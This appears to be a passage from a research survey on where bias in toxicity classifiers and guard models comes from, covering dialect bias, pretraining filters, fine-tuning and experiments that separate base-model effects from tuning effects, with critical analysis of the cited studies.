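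Modelling annotators separately moves the choice of whose judgment to follow from the labelling, where it may go unnoticed, to the platform's policy, but does not make that choice neutral. A model that predicts a single label already has the choice built in, and Chance and colleagues cite research showing that datasets and models disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western, college-educated annotators.

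### Attempts to remove dialect bias

Researchers have tried to remove dialect bias by changing the training method, the model or the labels. How well each attempt works is also evidence about where the bias comes from.

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, which tries to hide dialect from the classifier. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. From these numbers, a classifier predicts whether the tweet is toxic, and a second model, the adversary, predicts whether it is in AAE. After training the adversary, the researchers adjust the encoder and classifier to minimise:

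*α* × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − *α*) × (distance of the adversary's answer from 0.5)

An output of 0.5 means the adversary is guessing. The researchers set *α* to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect. Training then alternates between the adversary and the other two parts.

On AAE tweets in the Founta dataset, the false positive rate for abusive language fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. On the Davidson dataset, the false positive rate for offensive language rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues suggest that this test was unreliable because annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets as toxic, leaving only 49 acceptable ones to test on. But the method also failed to help on a separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets, which the researchers assumed to be harmless. A more likely reason is that the training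 data had hardly any AAE tweets labelled acceptable from which the classifier could learn to distinguish the dialect from toxicity.

The adversary could still recognise AAE fairly well after training. Stronger attempts to hide the dialect eventually made accuracy on the toxicity labels fall sharply. This would be expected if the labels partly depend on dialect, because a classifier would then need to detect the dialect to predict them.

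Halevy and colleagues tried to improve how the model interprets AAE. In their ensemble, a general classifier first checks each tweet. If it flags a tweet that a dialect detector identifies as AAE, a specialist classifier makes the final decision. To build the specialist, the researchers further pretrained BERT on unlabelled tweets by AAE users, then trained it on the labelled AAE tweets.

On the Founta dataset, the ensemble wrongly flagged 18.3% of acceptable AAE tweets, compared with 22.9% for BERT alone. But the test set contained only about 17 such tweets, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet per training run. On a combination of four datasets, the rate fell from 30.0% to 27.7%. If unfamiliarity with AAE were the main cause, the extra pretraining should have helped more. However, the specialist still learned to identify toxicity from the same labels, which limited how much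 it could improve.

Halevy and colleagues read 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble had supposedly misclassified and thought the original label was wrong for six of them. In five of those six, annotators had marked a harmless tweet as toxic and the ensemble had correctly accepted it, so the test understated the ensemble's benefit. The researchers concluded that the data needs relabelling.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* compares relabelling with several automatic debiasing methods. The researchers trained the same pretrained model, RoBERTa-large, on different versions of the Founta dataset. One automatic method kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for the model to learn, on the theory that models learn shortcuts from easy examples. Another trained the classifier alongside a second model that used only dialect, so that the classifier would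 rely on other features.

For the relabelled version, GPT-3 rewrote AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten version of a toxic tweet as non-toxic, the researchers changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. In a sample of 50, the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes.

| Training method | False positive rate on AAE tweets | Gap in flag rates between Black and white authors |
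|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Trained alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

The last column comes from tweets by authors who reported their own race. Keeping only the hardest tweets reduced false positives on AAE but left the gap between Black and white authors almost unchanged. The same method worked better for harmless mentions of minority groups, cutting their false positive rate from 10.2% to 6.3%. The two biases may have different sources, which would explain this difference. Choosing among correctly labelled examples can weaken a false link between "gay" and abuse, but if annotators have labelled harmless AAE as toxic, the remaining tweets will still have the wrong labels.

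Relabelling is the most direct test of whether labels cause the disparity, because the pretrained model and the tweets stayed the same. It reduced the gap between Black and white authors by about a third, so at least some of that gap came from the labels. But the method was crude, because every change turned a toxic label into a non-toxic one, which would make almost any classifier less likely to flag AAE as toxic, and GPT-3 sometimes removed swearwords as it translated. The researchers caution against using it on real platforms and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts instead. The remaining 3.7 points could come from labels the method failed to correct, from RoBERTa's pretraining or from real differences between the tweets.

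## What pretraining text contributes

Pretraining text can contribute to a disparity in two ways, and it may be a source of the gap that remained after relabelling. Developers may remove writing by or about a group before training, which leaves the model with few examples of how that group writes. The text they keep may also link a group's name with hostility, and a moderation classifier built on the model may carry that link over.

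### What developers remove

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes pornography and hate speech. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers clean such text. Some developers delete anything that contains a word on a blocklist. Others run a toxicity classifier over the text, or keep only pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Recent reports tend to give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the filtering, and those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 mention no filter for harmful text.

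C4, the corpus behind Google's T5 model, is much better documented. Its developers started from the April 2019 Common Crawl and deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of search suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs for gay and Black people. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with and without this filter. The filter removed about 8% of the pages, which held 21% of the text. Only 31% of the removed pages fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

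Dodge and colleagues then estimated the dialect of each page with Blodgett and colleagues' model. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The method itself may account for part of this gap, because the dialect model may treat some of the listed words as signs of AAE.

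C4 would contain little AAE even without the word list. Pages in AAE make up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and restoring the 42% that the list removed would raise their share only to about 0.11%. AAE may be rare on ordinary web pages, or C4's other filters may have removed it. One of them dropped every page that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English.

Mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely identity mentions to be removed. In a sample of removed pages, Dodge and colleagues judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were therefore probably the kind the list was meant to remove, but the rest included discussions of same-sex marriage and dating. Dixon and colleagues had to add harmless context of this sort to their training data to reduce false positives.

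Filters unrelated to toxicity can also remove text unevenly. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify their creators, then applied ten filters that developers use to select well-written English. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of the pages mixed languages, but detectors also misclassified English text as another language when it contained foreign names of people, places or products. Quality filters slightly favoured pages by people in prestigious occupations.

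Lucy and colleagues found that the filters favoured individuals over organisations. They had expected the reverse, because organisations can afford editors. The rules developed for the language model Gopher, for instance, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The study did not cover race or gender, because people rarely state them on such pages.

### An audit of filters and guard models

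*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, examines filters and guard models together. If both react to the same groups, a model may learn little about those groups, and a guard model may block what the model writes about them. The researchers searched 102,727 English pages from Common Crawl for sentences that mentioned a gender or nationality. They also used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender and country of birth of people named in the text.

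The study tested four pretraining filters and three guard models. Two of the filters are word lists: HateBase, which consists of slurs, and the list used for C4, which is mostly sexual vocabulary. The other two are classifiers. One was built for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and trained on comments labelled for Jigsaw. The other, HateBERT, was trained on text from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The guard models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model. The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged. Cisgender people are those who are not transgender.

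| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
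| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The C4 word list and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The other three filters showed little difference. Flag rates also varied widely by region. Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.5% of sentences with Western European mentions and 51.8% of those with Eastern Asian mentions.

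The researchers calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that, by their description, at least one filter had already flagged, so the percentages do not show how much of all the text about a group a filter would remove. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, A and B, and a word list flags 100 sentences about each. If other filters flag another 100 sentences about A but only 25 about B, the word list's rate among flagged sentences is 50% for A and 80% for B. Yet the word list flags 1% of all the sentences about each group, and the filters together flag fewer sentences about B.

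The published rates do not fully match that description either. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. More than a fifth of those sentences must therefore have no flag, and the denominator of the percentages is unclear.

The guard models' results depend on the same set of sentences, and their verdicts partly match those of the C4 word list. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge both agreed with the list at about 0.5 and Llama Guard 3 at 0.25. The list flagged transgender mentions 1.6 times as often as cisgender ones. The guard models had similar ratios of 1.5 for MD-Judge, 1.6 for Qwen3Guard and 1.8 for Llama Guard 3. A guard model that reacted to sexual vocabulary and ignored the word "transgender" could produce much of this gap.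 The audit did not include matched pairs, which would show whether the identity itself matters.

Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard model labeled between 1.5% and 4.2% "unsafe." These sentences are closer to ordinary web text than the flagged ones, so a breakdown by identity group would have been more informative here, but the researchers broke the verdicts down only by type of harm. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters covers.

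Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier study provides better evidence on women. It used the same August 2024 crawl and counted all sentences that named a person, whether or not a filter had flagged them. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from former colonies and ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
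|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed sentences naming women nearly twice as often as those naming men, so the disparity does not come from how the 2026 audit chose its sentences. But the absolute rates are far lower than the audit's 47% and 61%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but their results for the two quality filters, which removed much more text, point the other way. A corpus filtered with both the word list and the Reddit-based filter would probably keep a larger share of its sentences about women than of those about men. The study has no comparable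 figures for transgender people.

The audit's results for Central America need particular caution. Three very different systems flagged at least 95% of the sentences about the region, possibly because a single website repeated almost the same sentence on many pages. An adult site that lists people by nationality could do this, and the low rates from HateBase and HateBERT suggest that the sentences were sexual rather than hateful. The researchers do not describe removing duplicates or say how many Central American sentences they had, beyond a minimum of 50 per region. Their margins of error treat each sentence as independent, so hundreds of copies of one advertisement would look like strong evidence.

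Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept described the characters in a story, including an African-American drag queen.

These figures probably exaggerate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed. When one system flags a sentence and another accepts it, at least one of them must be wrong by any single standard. The students also weighed the harm of removing a document against the harm of keeping it, rather than judging whether it broke a platform's rules. Their reasons for keeping text more often concerned practical information (76 sentences) or political viewpoints (54) than the representation of a group (37). Similar texts could get opposite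 verdicts. The researchers list an advertisement for webcam performers among the texts to remove because it objectified sex workers, and one for call girls among those to keep because removing it would make sex workers less visible. The students' agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.46) across their 500 decisions.

### When moderation data filters the next model's text

Dolma's filter can pass a bias in its training labels on to a language model trained on the filtered text, as can Perspective, which Google and DeepMind have used to clean pretraining text. If developers then tune that model to moderate posts, a bias in Jigsaw's labels could affect a guard model whose developers never used those labels.

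A filter's bias may change when it passes to a model trained on the filtered text. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 pages that mention "gay", of which 1,000 are abusive. A filter that catches 80% of the abusive pages and wrongly removes 20% of the acceptable ones leaves 200 abusive pages and 7,200 acceptable ones. The next model trains on 26% fewer pages that mention the word, but the abusive share has fallen from 10% to less than 3%. Although the filter over-flags the word, the word is less associated with abuse in the new model's training data than in the original crawl.

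Filtering does more harm when the filter cannot separate harmless text from abuse. A word list that deletes every page with a reclaimed slur leaves no friendly uses for the model to learn from. A classifier that mistakes African American English for abuse makes the dialect rarer in the corpus, so the next model may be less able to interpret it. A filter that misses implied hostility leaves it in the corpus but removes the explicit abuse that might have helped the model recognise it.

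Some evidence suggests that removing toxic text from pretraining data makes models worse at identifying toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites earlier research with this result. In the paper's own experiment, researchers added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to C4 and pretrained models on the mixture. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing, but the researchers could also detect toxicity more accurately from the models' internal activity, which made it easier to steer them away from toxic output afterwards. These results concern toxicity in general, not differences between groups.

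The loop is therefore plausible, but its last step lacks a direct test. Researchers could pretrain one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, tune both on the same moderation examples and compare their errors for each group. The effect of filtering may be small for text that only names people, because Stranisci and Hardmeier's classifier trained on Jigsaw comments removed less than 1% of such sentences for every group, and Perspective removed about 0.1%. The effect could be larger for a community's own speech, as the loss of AAE pages from C4 suggests. Dolma's developers checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English, which Stranisci and Hardmeier call a notable exception.

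### Whether a base model's bias survives fine-tuning

The text that remains after filtering can still favour some groups over others. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned certain ethnicities. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", compared with 65.7% in those mentioning "Arab". They also tested a T5-based question-answering model with questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. This matches the skew in the corpus, but as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the skew caused the bias.

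According to the bias transfer hypothesis, associations like these carry over to classifiers built on the model. Steed and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa to detect toxicity in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used. Before fine-tuning, they had the model complete sentences such as "the gay person is …" for 50 identity terms and measured how negative the likely completions were for each term. After fine-tuning, they measured the classifier's false positive rate for each term.

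Terms with more negative completions tended to have higher false positive rates, with a correlation of 0.59. But the same terms tend to appear in toxic comments in the fine-tuning data, so the correlation cannot show which source is responsible. Steed and colleagues therefore ran a regression that included both factors. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.3% rise in the false positive rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in negative completions was associated with a rise of only 3.7%.

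They also trained some classifiers without pretraining, and removed every comment containing the identity terms from some of the fine-tuning datasets. The table shows how closely each classifier's pattern of bias across identity terms matched that of the ordinary pretrained classifier. A value of 1 means the patterns were identical.

| | Fine-tuning data unchanged | All identity mentions removed |
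|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the comparison) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either fine-tuning data or pretraining alone can produce much of the pattern, which disappears only when both sources are gone. This explains why removing one seemed to have little effect. It also means that a failed attempt to fix the base model does not show that the base model was unbiased. Steed and colleagues, whose classifier labelled "gay" toxic even when the word appeared alone, suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that it is often an insult.

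The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the classifier without pretraining was 67% accurate, compared with 94% for the pretrained one, so its errors may not show much about what a better model would learn from the fine-tuning data. Second, correlations compare the pattern of bias, so they can miss a change in its size. For the pretrained classifier, removing 10% of a term's mentions was associated with a 7.2% fall in its false positive rate, even though the same terms remained the worst affected.

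Steed and colleagues found even less transfer in a second task, predicting people's occupations from online biographies. They used SentDebias, which estimates the direction in the model's word representations that corresponds to gender and subtracts it. This reduced the base model's association between pronouns and occupations. After fine-tuning, however, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to correctly identify a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

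### Giving a model partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) produced four versions of RoBERTa by continuing its pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news or Reddit. The four corpora were of similar size, and a classifier had removed potentially hateful posts from them. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on the same hate speech dataset with the same settings.

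The extra text changed the models' political leanings. On a scale of social views from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03, though most other shifts were much smaller. The table shows how well four of the resulting classifiers handled hate speech aimed at different groups, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Extra text | Black people | LGBTQ people | Women | Christians | Men | White people |
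|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models are better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their data support the claim about minorities more strongly. Both left-leaning models scored higher than both right-leaning ones on hate speech against Black, Muslim, LGBTQ, Asian and Latino people and against women, though not against Jewish people. But the model trained on right-wing Reddit posts scored lowest on hate speech against men, and the model trained on right-wing news beat the one trained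 on left-wing news by only about a tenth of a point on hate speech against white people.

Most of the differences are between one and three points, and the researchers do not give margins of error for individual groups. Overall scores varied by up to 0.7 points between training runs, and scores for a single group probably vary more. The right-leaning models were also slightly worse overall, which could lower scores for many groups without any bias against those groups.

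Some individual errors fit a political explanation better. Both right-leaning models failed to flag a post complaining that people on the far right supported "race mixing with asians". Both left-leaning models missed a joke accusing priests of child abuse, which the dataset counts as hate speech against Christians, but the original RoBERTa missed it too.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Feng and colleagues found that pretraining text affects hate speech detection, while Steed and colleagues found that fine-tuning data explains most of the bias. Both findings can be true. Feng and colleagues kept the fine-tuning data the same, so differences between their classifiers must come from the extra pretraining or from chance. Their design cannot show how much changing the labelled examples would have mattered by comparison. Steed and colleagues compared the two influences, and a pretraining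 effect of one to three points could easily look minor beside the effect of the fine-tuning data.

The two studies also changed the model differently. Extra text gives a model new information, whereas adding noise to its weights or subtracting a gender direction only tries to remove information. If the model stores an association in several places, removing it from one may have little effect. Even the extra pretraining is an imperfect test of what the original corpus contributed, because RoBERTa had already learned from a lot of other text.

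The two studies also measured bias differently. Steed and colleagues counted false positives on comments mentioning an identity term, while Feng and colleagues used an overall score for each target group, which combines over-flagging and missed abuse. Pretraining may matter more for missed abuse than for over-flagging. To recognise the remark about "race mixing" as racist, a model has to know an idea that a limited set of labelled posts may never explain. Flagging a harmless sentence because it contains "gay" requires only an association with one word, which the fine-tuning data can easily supply.

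Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared several sources of bias. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on toxicity data from Jigsaw and measured the gaps in error rates between groups defined by gender, race and religion. To measure bias from pretraining, they used three published tests of stereotypes. Models that scored as more biased on one test before fine-tuning had larger gaps afterwards, but those that scored as more biased on another had smaller gaps, and the third test gave no consistent result. The positive relationship appeared only after the researchers balanced the data used to measure the gaps. A study's conclusion about whether bias transfers from pretraining could therefore depend on which test it used.

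They then measured how much the share of toxic comments and the number of comments about each group differed between groups in the fine-tuning data. For RoBERTa and ALBERT, both measures were positively correlated with the gaps, sometimes as strongly as 0.99. But each correlation appears to be based on only three data points, one each for gender, race and religion. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.997 to be statistically significant, and none did. In *Thesis Distillation* (2023), her later summary of this research, Elsafoury reports that the correlations between sources of bias and fairness were mostly insignificant.

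The interventions provide stronger evidence. Elsafoury and colleagues used SentDebias to remove bias from the models before fine-tuning, but in most cases this did not consistently reduce the gaps. They also changed the fine-tuning data by swapping identity terms, so that each group appeared in the same sentences. For RoBERTa, the share of toxic comments caught differed between religious groups by 16 percentage points. Swapping terms cut this gap to 0.3 points, while SentDebias cut it only to 10, but swapping also raised the equivalent gap for race from 1.1 points to 3.8. The researchers created the test data with the same swapping method, so the classifiers may have done well partly because the test data resembled their training data.

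Reducing bias in a model before its final fine-tuning can nevertheless have a lasting effect. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned a language model with an objective that penalised bias. They then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned it on another task without further measures against bias. In tests that included hate speech and toxicity detection, the earlier treatment could reduce bias in the final classifier. Steed and colleagues see this as compatible with their findings, because both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. The result from Jin and colleagues also means that bias in a finished classifier may come from an intermediate stage of training rather than the original corpus or the final dataset.

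### Prompting without fine-tuning

These classifiers all learned from thousands of labelled examples, which could have overwritten associations from pretraining. A platform that instead puts its policy in a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its system may inherit more bias from pretraining than the earlier research suggests.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested this with Llama, Mistral and Falcon models, though on tasks other than moderation. They argue that earlier studies may conflict because those studies used different tests to measure bias in the base model and bias after adaptation, so they used the same measure for both. The models read sentences about two people with different occupations and decided which person a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers compared how often a model chose that occupation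 for male and for female pronouns.

The bias towards each occupation before prompting correlated strongly with the bias afterwards, at 0.94 or above. The correlations were at least 0.69 on questions about religion and at least 0.47 on questions about sexual orientation. Examples in the prompt that contradicted the stereotypes could reduce the bias, but the correlations stayed at 0.90 or above.

A strong correlation is unsurprising when the weights are the same, and Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that it shows causation. Their main experiments used instruction-tuned models, so the bias they measured before prompting could have come from either pretraining or instruction tuning. The correlations were also strong when they repeated the test on base models.

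The size of the bias varied more than its pattern. A simple prompt reduced the average difference between male and female pronouns from 22% to 10% in the largest Llama model, but only from 37% to 28% in the smaller one. If moderation prompts work the same way, a carefully written policy could shrink a disparity while leaving the same groups worst affected.

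## Experiments that separate pretraining from later tuning

Researchers have three main ways of separating the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning.

The simplest experiment is to give a base model and its tuned version the same test. Developers publish many such pairs, so the comparison is easy to run, but the base model may be unable to do the test at all. A model that always picks the last option will score close to zero on many bias tests, whatever it learned from its corpus.

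Researchers can repeat this comparison on checkpoints saved throughout training to narrow down when a bias appears to one stage or part of one. This works only for models, such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers release intermediate checkpoints. Each stage also changes several things at once, including the data and the training method, so timing alone does not identify the cause.

A crossed design, in which researchers tune each of two base models on each of two datasets, comes closest to a controlled experiment. Comparing the four combinations shows whether a bias follows the base model or the tuning dataset. Each combination needs several training runs with different random seeds to account for chance variation.

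### Cognitive biases that appear after tuning

In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared base and tuned models on three cognitive biases. To test the certainty effect, they had the models choose between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. In the control version, the choice was between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, so neither prize was certain. The score is the share of questions on which the model picked the $3,000 option when it was certain, minus the share on which it did so in the control version.

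In the belief bias test, the models judged whether arguments were logically valid. One version of the score measures how much more often a model accepts valid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments about made-up objects.

| Model family | Certainty effect, base | Certainty effect, tuned | Belief bias, base | Belief bias, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
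| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

All of these increases were statistically significant except the rise in T5's certainty effect. An intermediate version of GPT-3, which had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 0.24 for the certainty effect, so both kinds of tuning may have contributed. But OpenAI has not published exactly how its versions differ.

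The base models may have learned biases despite their low scores. In a separate test with products, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. The researchers also gave Mistral's base model a few examples of the answer format, using arbitrary choices such as a white or a black shirt. Its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. Pretraining had probably given the model a bias that the original prompt did not bring out. The other base models still scored low with examples, and the researchers left open where the biases came from.

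### Crossing two base models with two datasets

Itzhak and colleagues returned to that question in 2025 by tuning OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, while Flan combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They tuned each combination with three random seeds and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 cognitive biases.

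The average scores for two of the biases show how to interpret such an experiment. One of these biases is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains.

| Bias | Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| | T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | OLMo | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| | T5 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The effect of the base model is the difference between the two rows, averaged over the datasets, and the effect of the dataset is the difference between the two columns, averaged over the base models. For belief bias, the effect of the base model is about 0.3 and the effect of the dataset is less than 0.01. All six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, so this bias depends mainly on the base model.

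Loss aversion shows the opposite pattern. The columns differ by about 0.24 and the rows by less than 0.03, so the bias seems to follow the tuning data. But with 32 biases to choose from, one could show this pattern by chance.

Changing the tuning dataset can also move the two base models' scores in opposite directions, a result that neither pretraining nor the tuning data explains alone. For mental accounting, which means treating money differently according to arbitrary categories, replacing Tulu-2 with Flan raised OLMo's score from −0.21 to 0.14 but lowered T5's from 0.08 to −0.02.

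The random seed strongly affected some biases. Three T5 models tuned on Flan, differing only in seed, scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, the favouring of one's own group. A researcher who trained each combination only once could have found either a clear in-group bias or almost none.

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, and models with different bases 1.33. Models tuned on the same data were on average 1.24 apart, and those tuned on different data 1.28. Only the grouping by base model was significantly tighter than random groupings, and even it was loose. Its silhouette score was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means that groups overlap and 1 that they are fully distinct. When the researchers compared answers to individual scenarios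 instead of averages, grouping by tuning data was also significant, but weaker than grouping by base model.

The method may have understated the influence of tuning. To save computing power, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Google's fully tuned Flan-T5 had a belief bias of 0.50, compared with 0.10 in this reproduction. But among six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fully tuned, the base model still predicted the pattern better than the tuning dataset did, so the lighter training probably does not explain the whole result.

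OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their pretraining corpora, so the experiment shows that something about the base model matters but does not establish that the pretraining text is responsible.

For moderation, the most important gap is that the stereotyping test found almost no stereotyping to explain. All four combinations had average scores between −0.06 and 0.02, which the researchers treat as indistinguishable from zero. The crossing experiment is good evidence about reasoning errors but provides little evidence about where social biases come from.

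### Why both findings can be true

Tuning can strengthen a bias whose pattern depends mainly on the base model. Belief bias, for example, was close to zero in both OLMo (0.04) and T5 (−0.03) before tuning. After tuning on either dataset, it was clearly negative in OLMo and positive in T5, so the base model largely determined its direction.

Someone comparing base and tuned models would classify this bias as induced by tuning, since the base models barely show it. A developer might then try to remove it by choosing another instruction dataset, but in this case that would have made almost no difference.

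### Stereotypes learned early in pretraining

Stereotypes develop differently during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the study of more than 780 checkpoints, used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

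In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the scores rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining, about when the model's general language ability was also improving fastest. On one of the two tests, the score in an early run rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, roughly 1% of the way through pretraining.

The researchers suspected that models learn stereotypes simply by learning which words occur together. To check this, they measured the association between two words *u* and *v* in samples of the pretraining text:

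PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) × P(*v*))]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. P(*u*, *v*) is the probability that *u* and *v* appear within 40 words of each other, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If "Italy" and "lazy" occur together twice as often as they would if they were unrelated, their PMI is 1. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy".

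The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the corpus linked the group more closely with the stereotyped word. This correlation was absent in untrained models, became consistently significant after 2,000 training steps and persisted through later tuning. It held after the researchers accounted for word frequency and sentence length.

Changing the corpus is a stronger test of cause, but the results were less consistent. Among 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Chance also affected the scores. On one test, the overall scores of ten models that differed only in their random seed fell within four percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. That category has only 72 pairs, so 19 points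 is about 14 pairs.

Tuning changed the strength of the stereotypes slightly and in no consistent direction. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. The researchers also disrupted these models' representation of the group's name, then restored the normal internal activity at one point in the network. Activity copied from the base model restored the tuned model's stereotyped preference about as well as the tuned model's own activity did. This suggests that tuning left the underlying representation largely intact.

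These scores reflect which sentence a model rates as more probable, and tuning could greatly change a model's moderation verdicts without changing the probability of "lazy" after "Italy". Tests that require an answer can give different results. Gadhia and Hoyle, for example, found that each stage of tuning changed the gender of characters in OLMo 3's stories. The checkpoint study included a question-answering test, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and the smaller models favoured particular answer letters even after tuning.

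### Two effects of post-training

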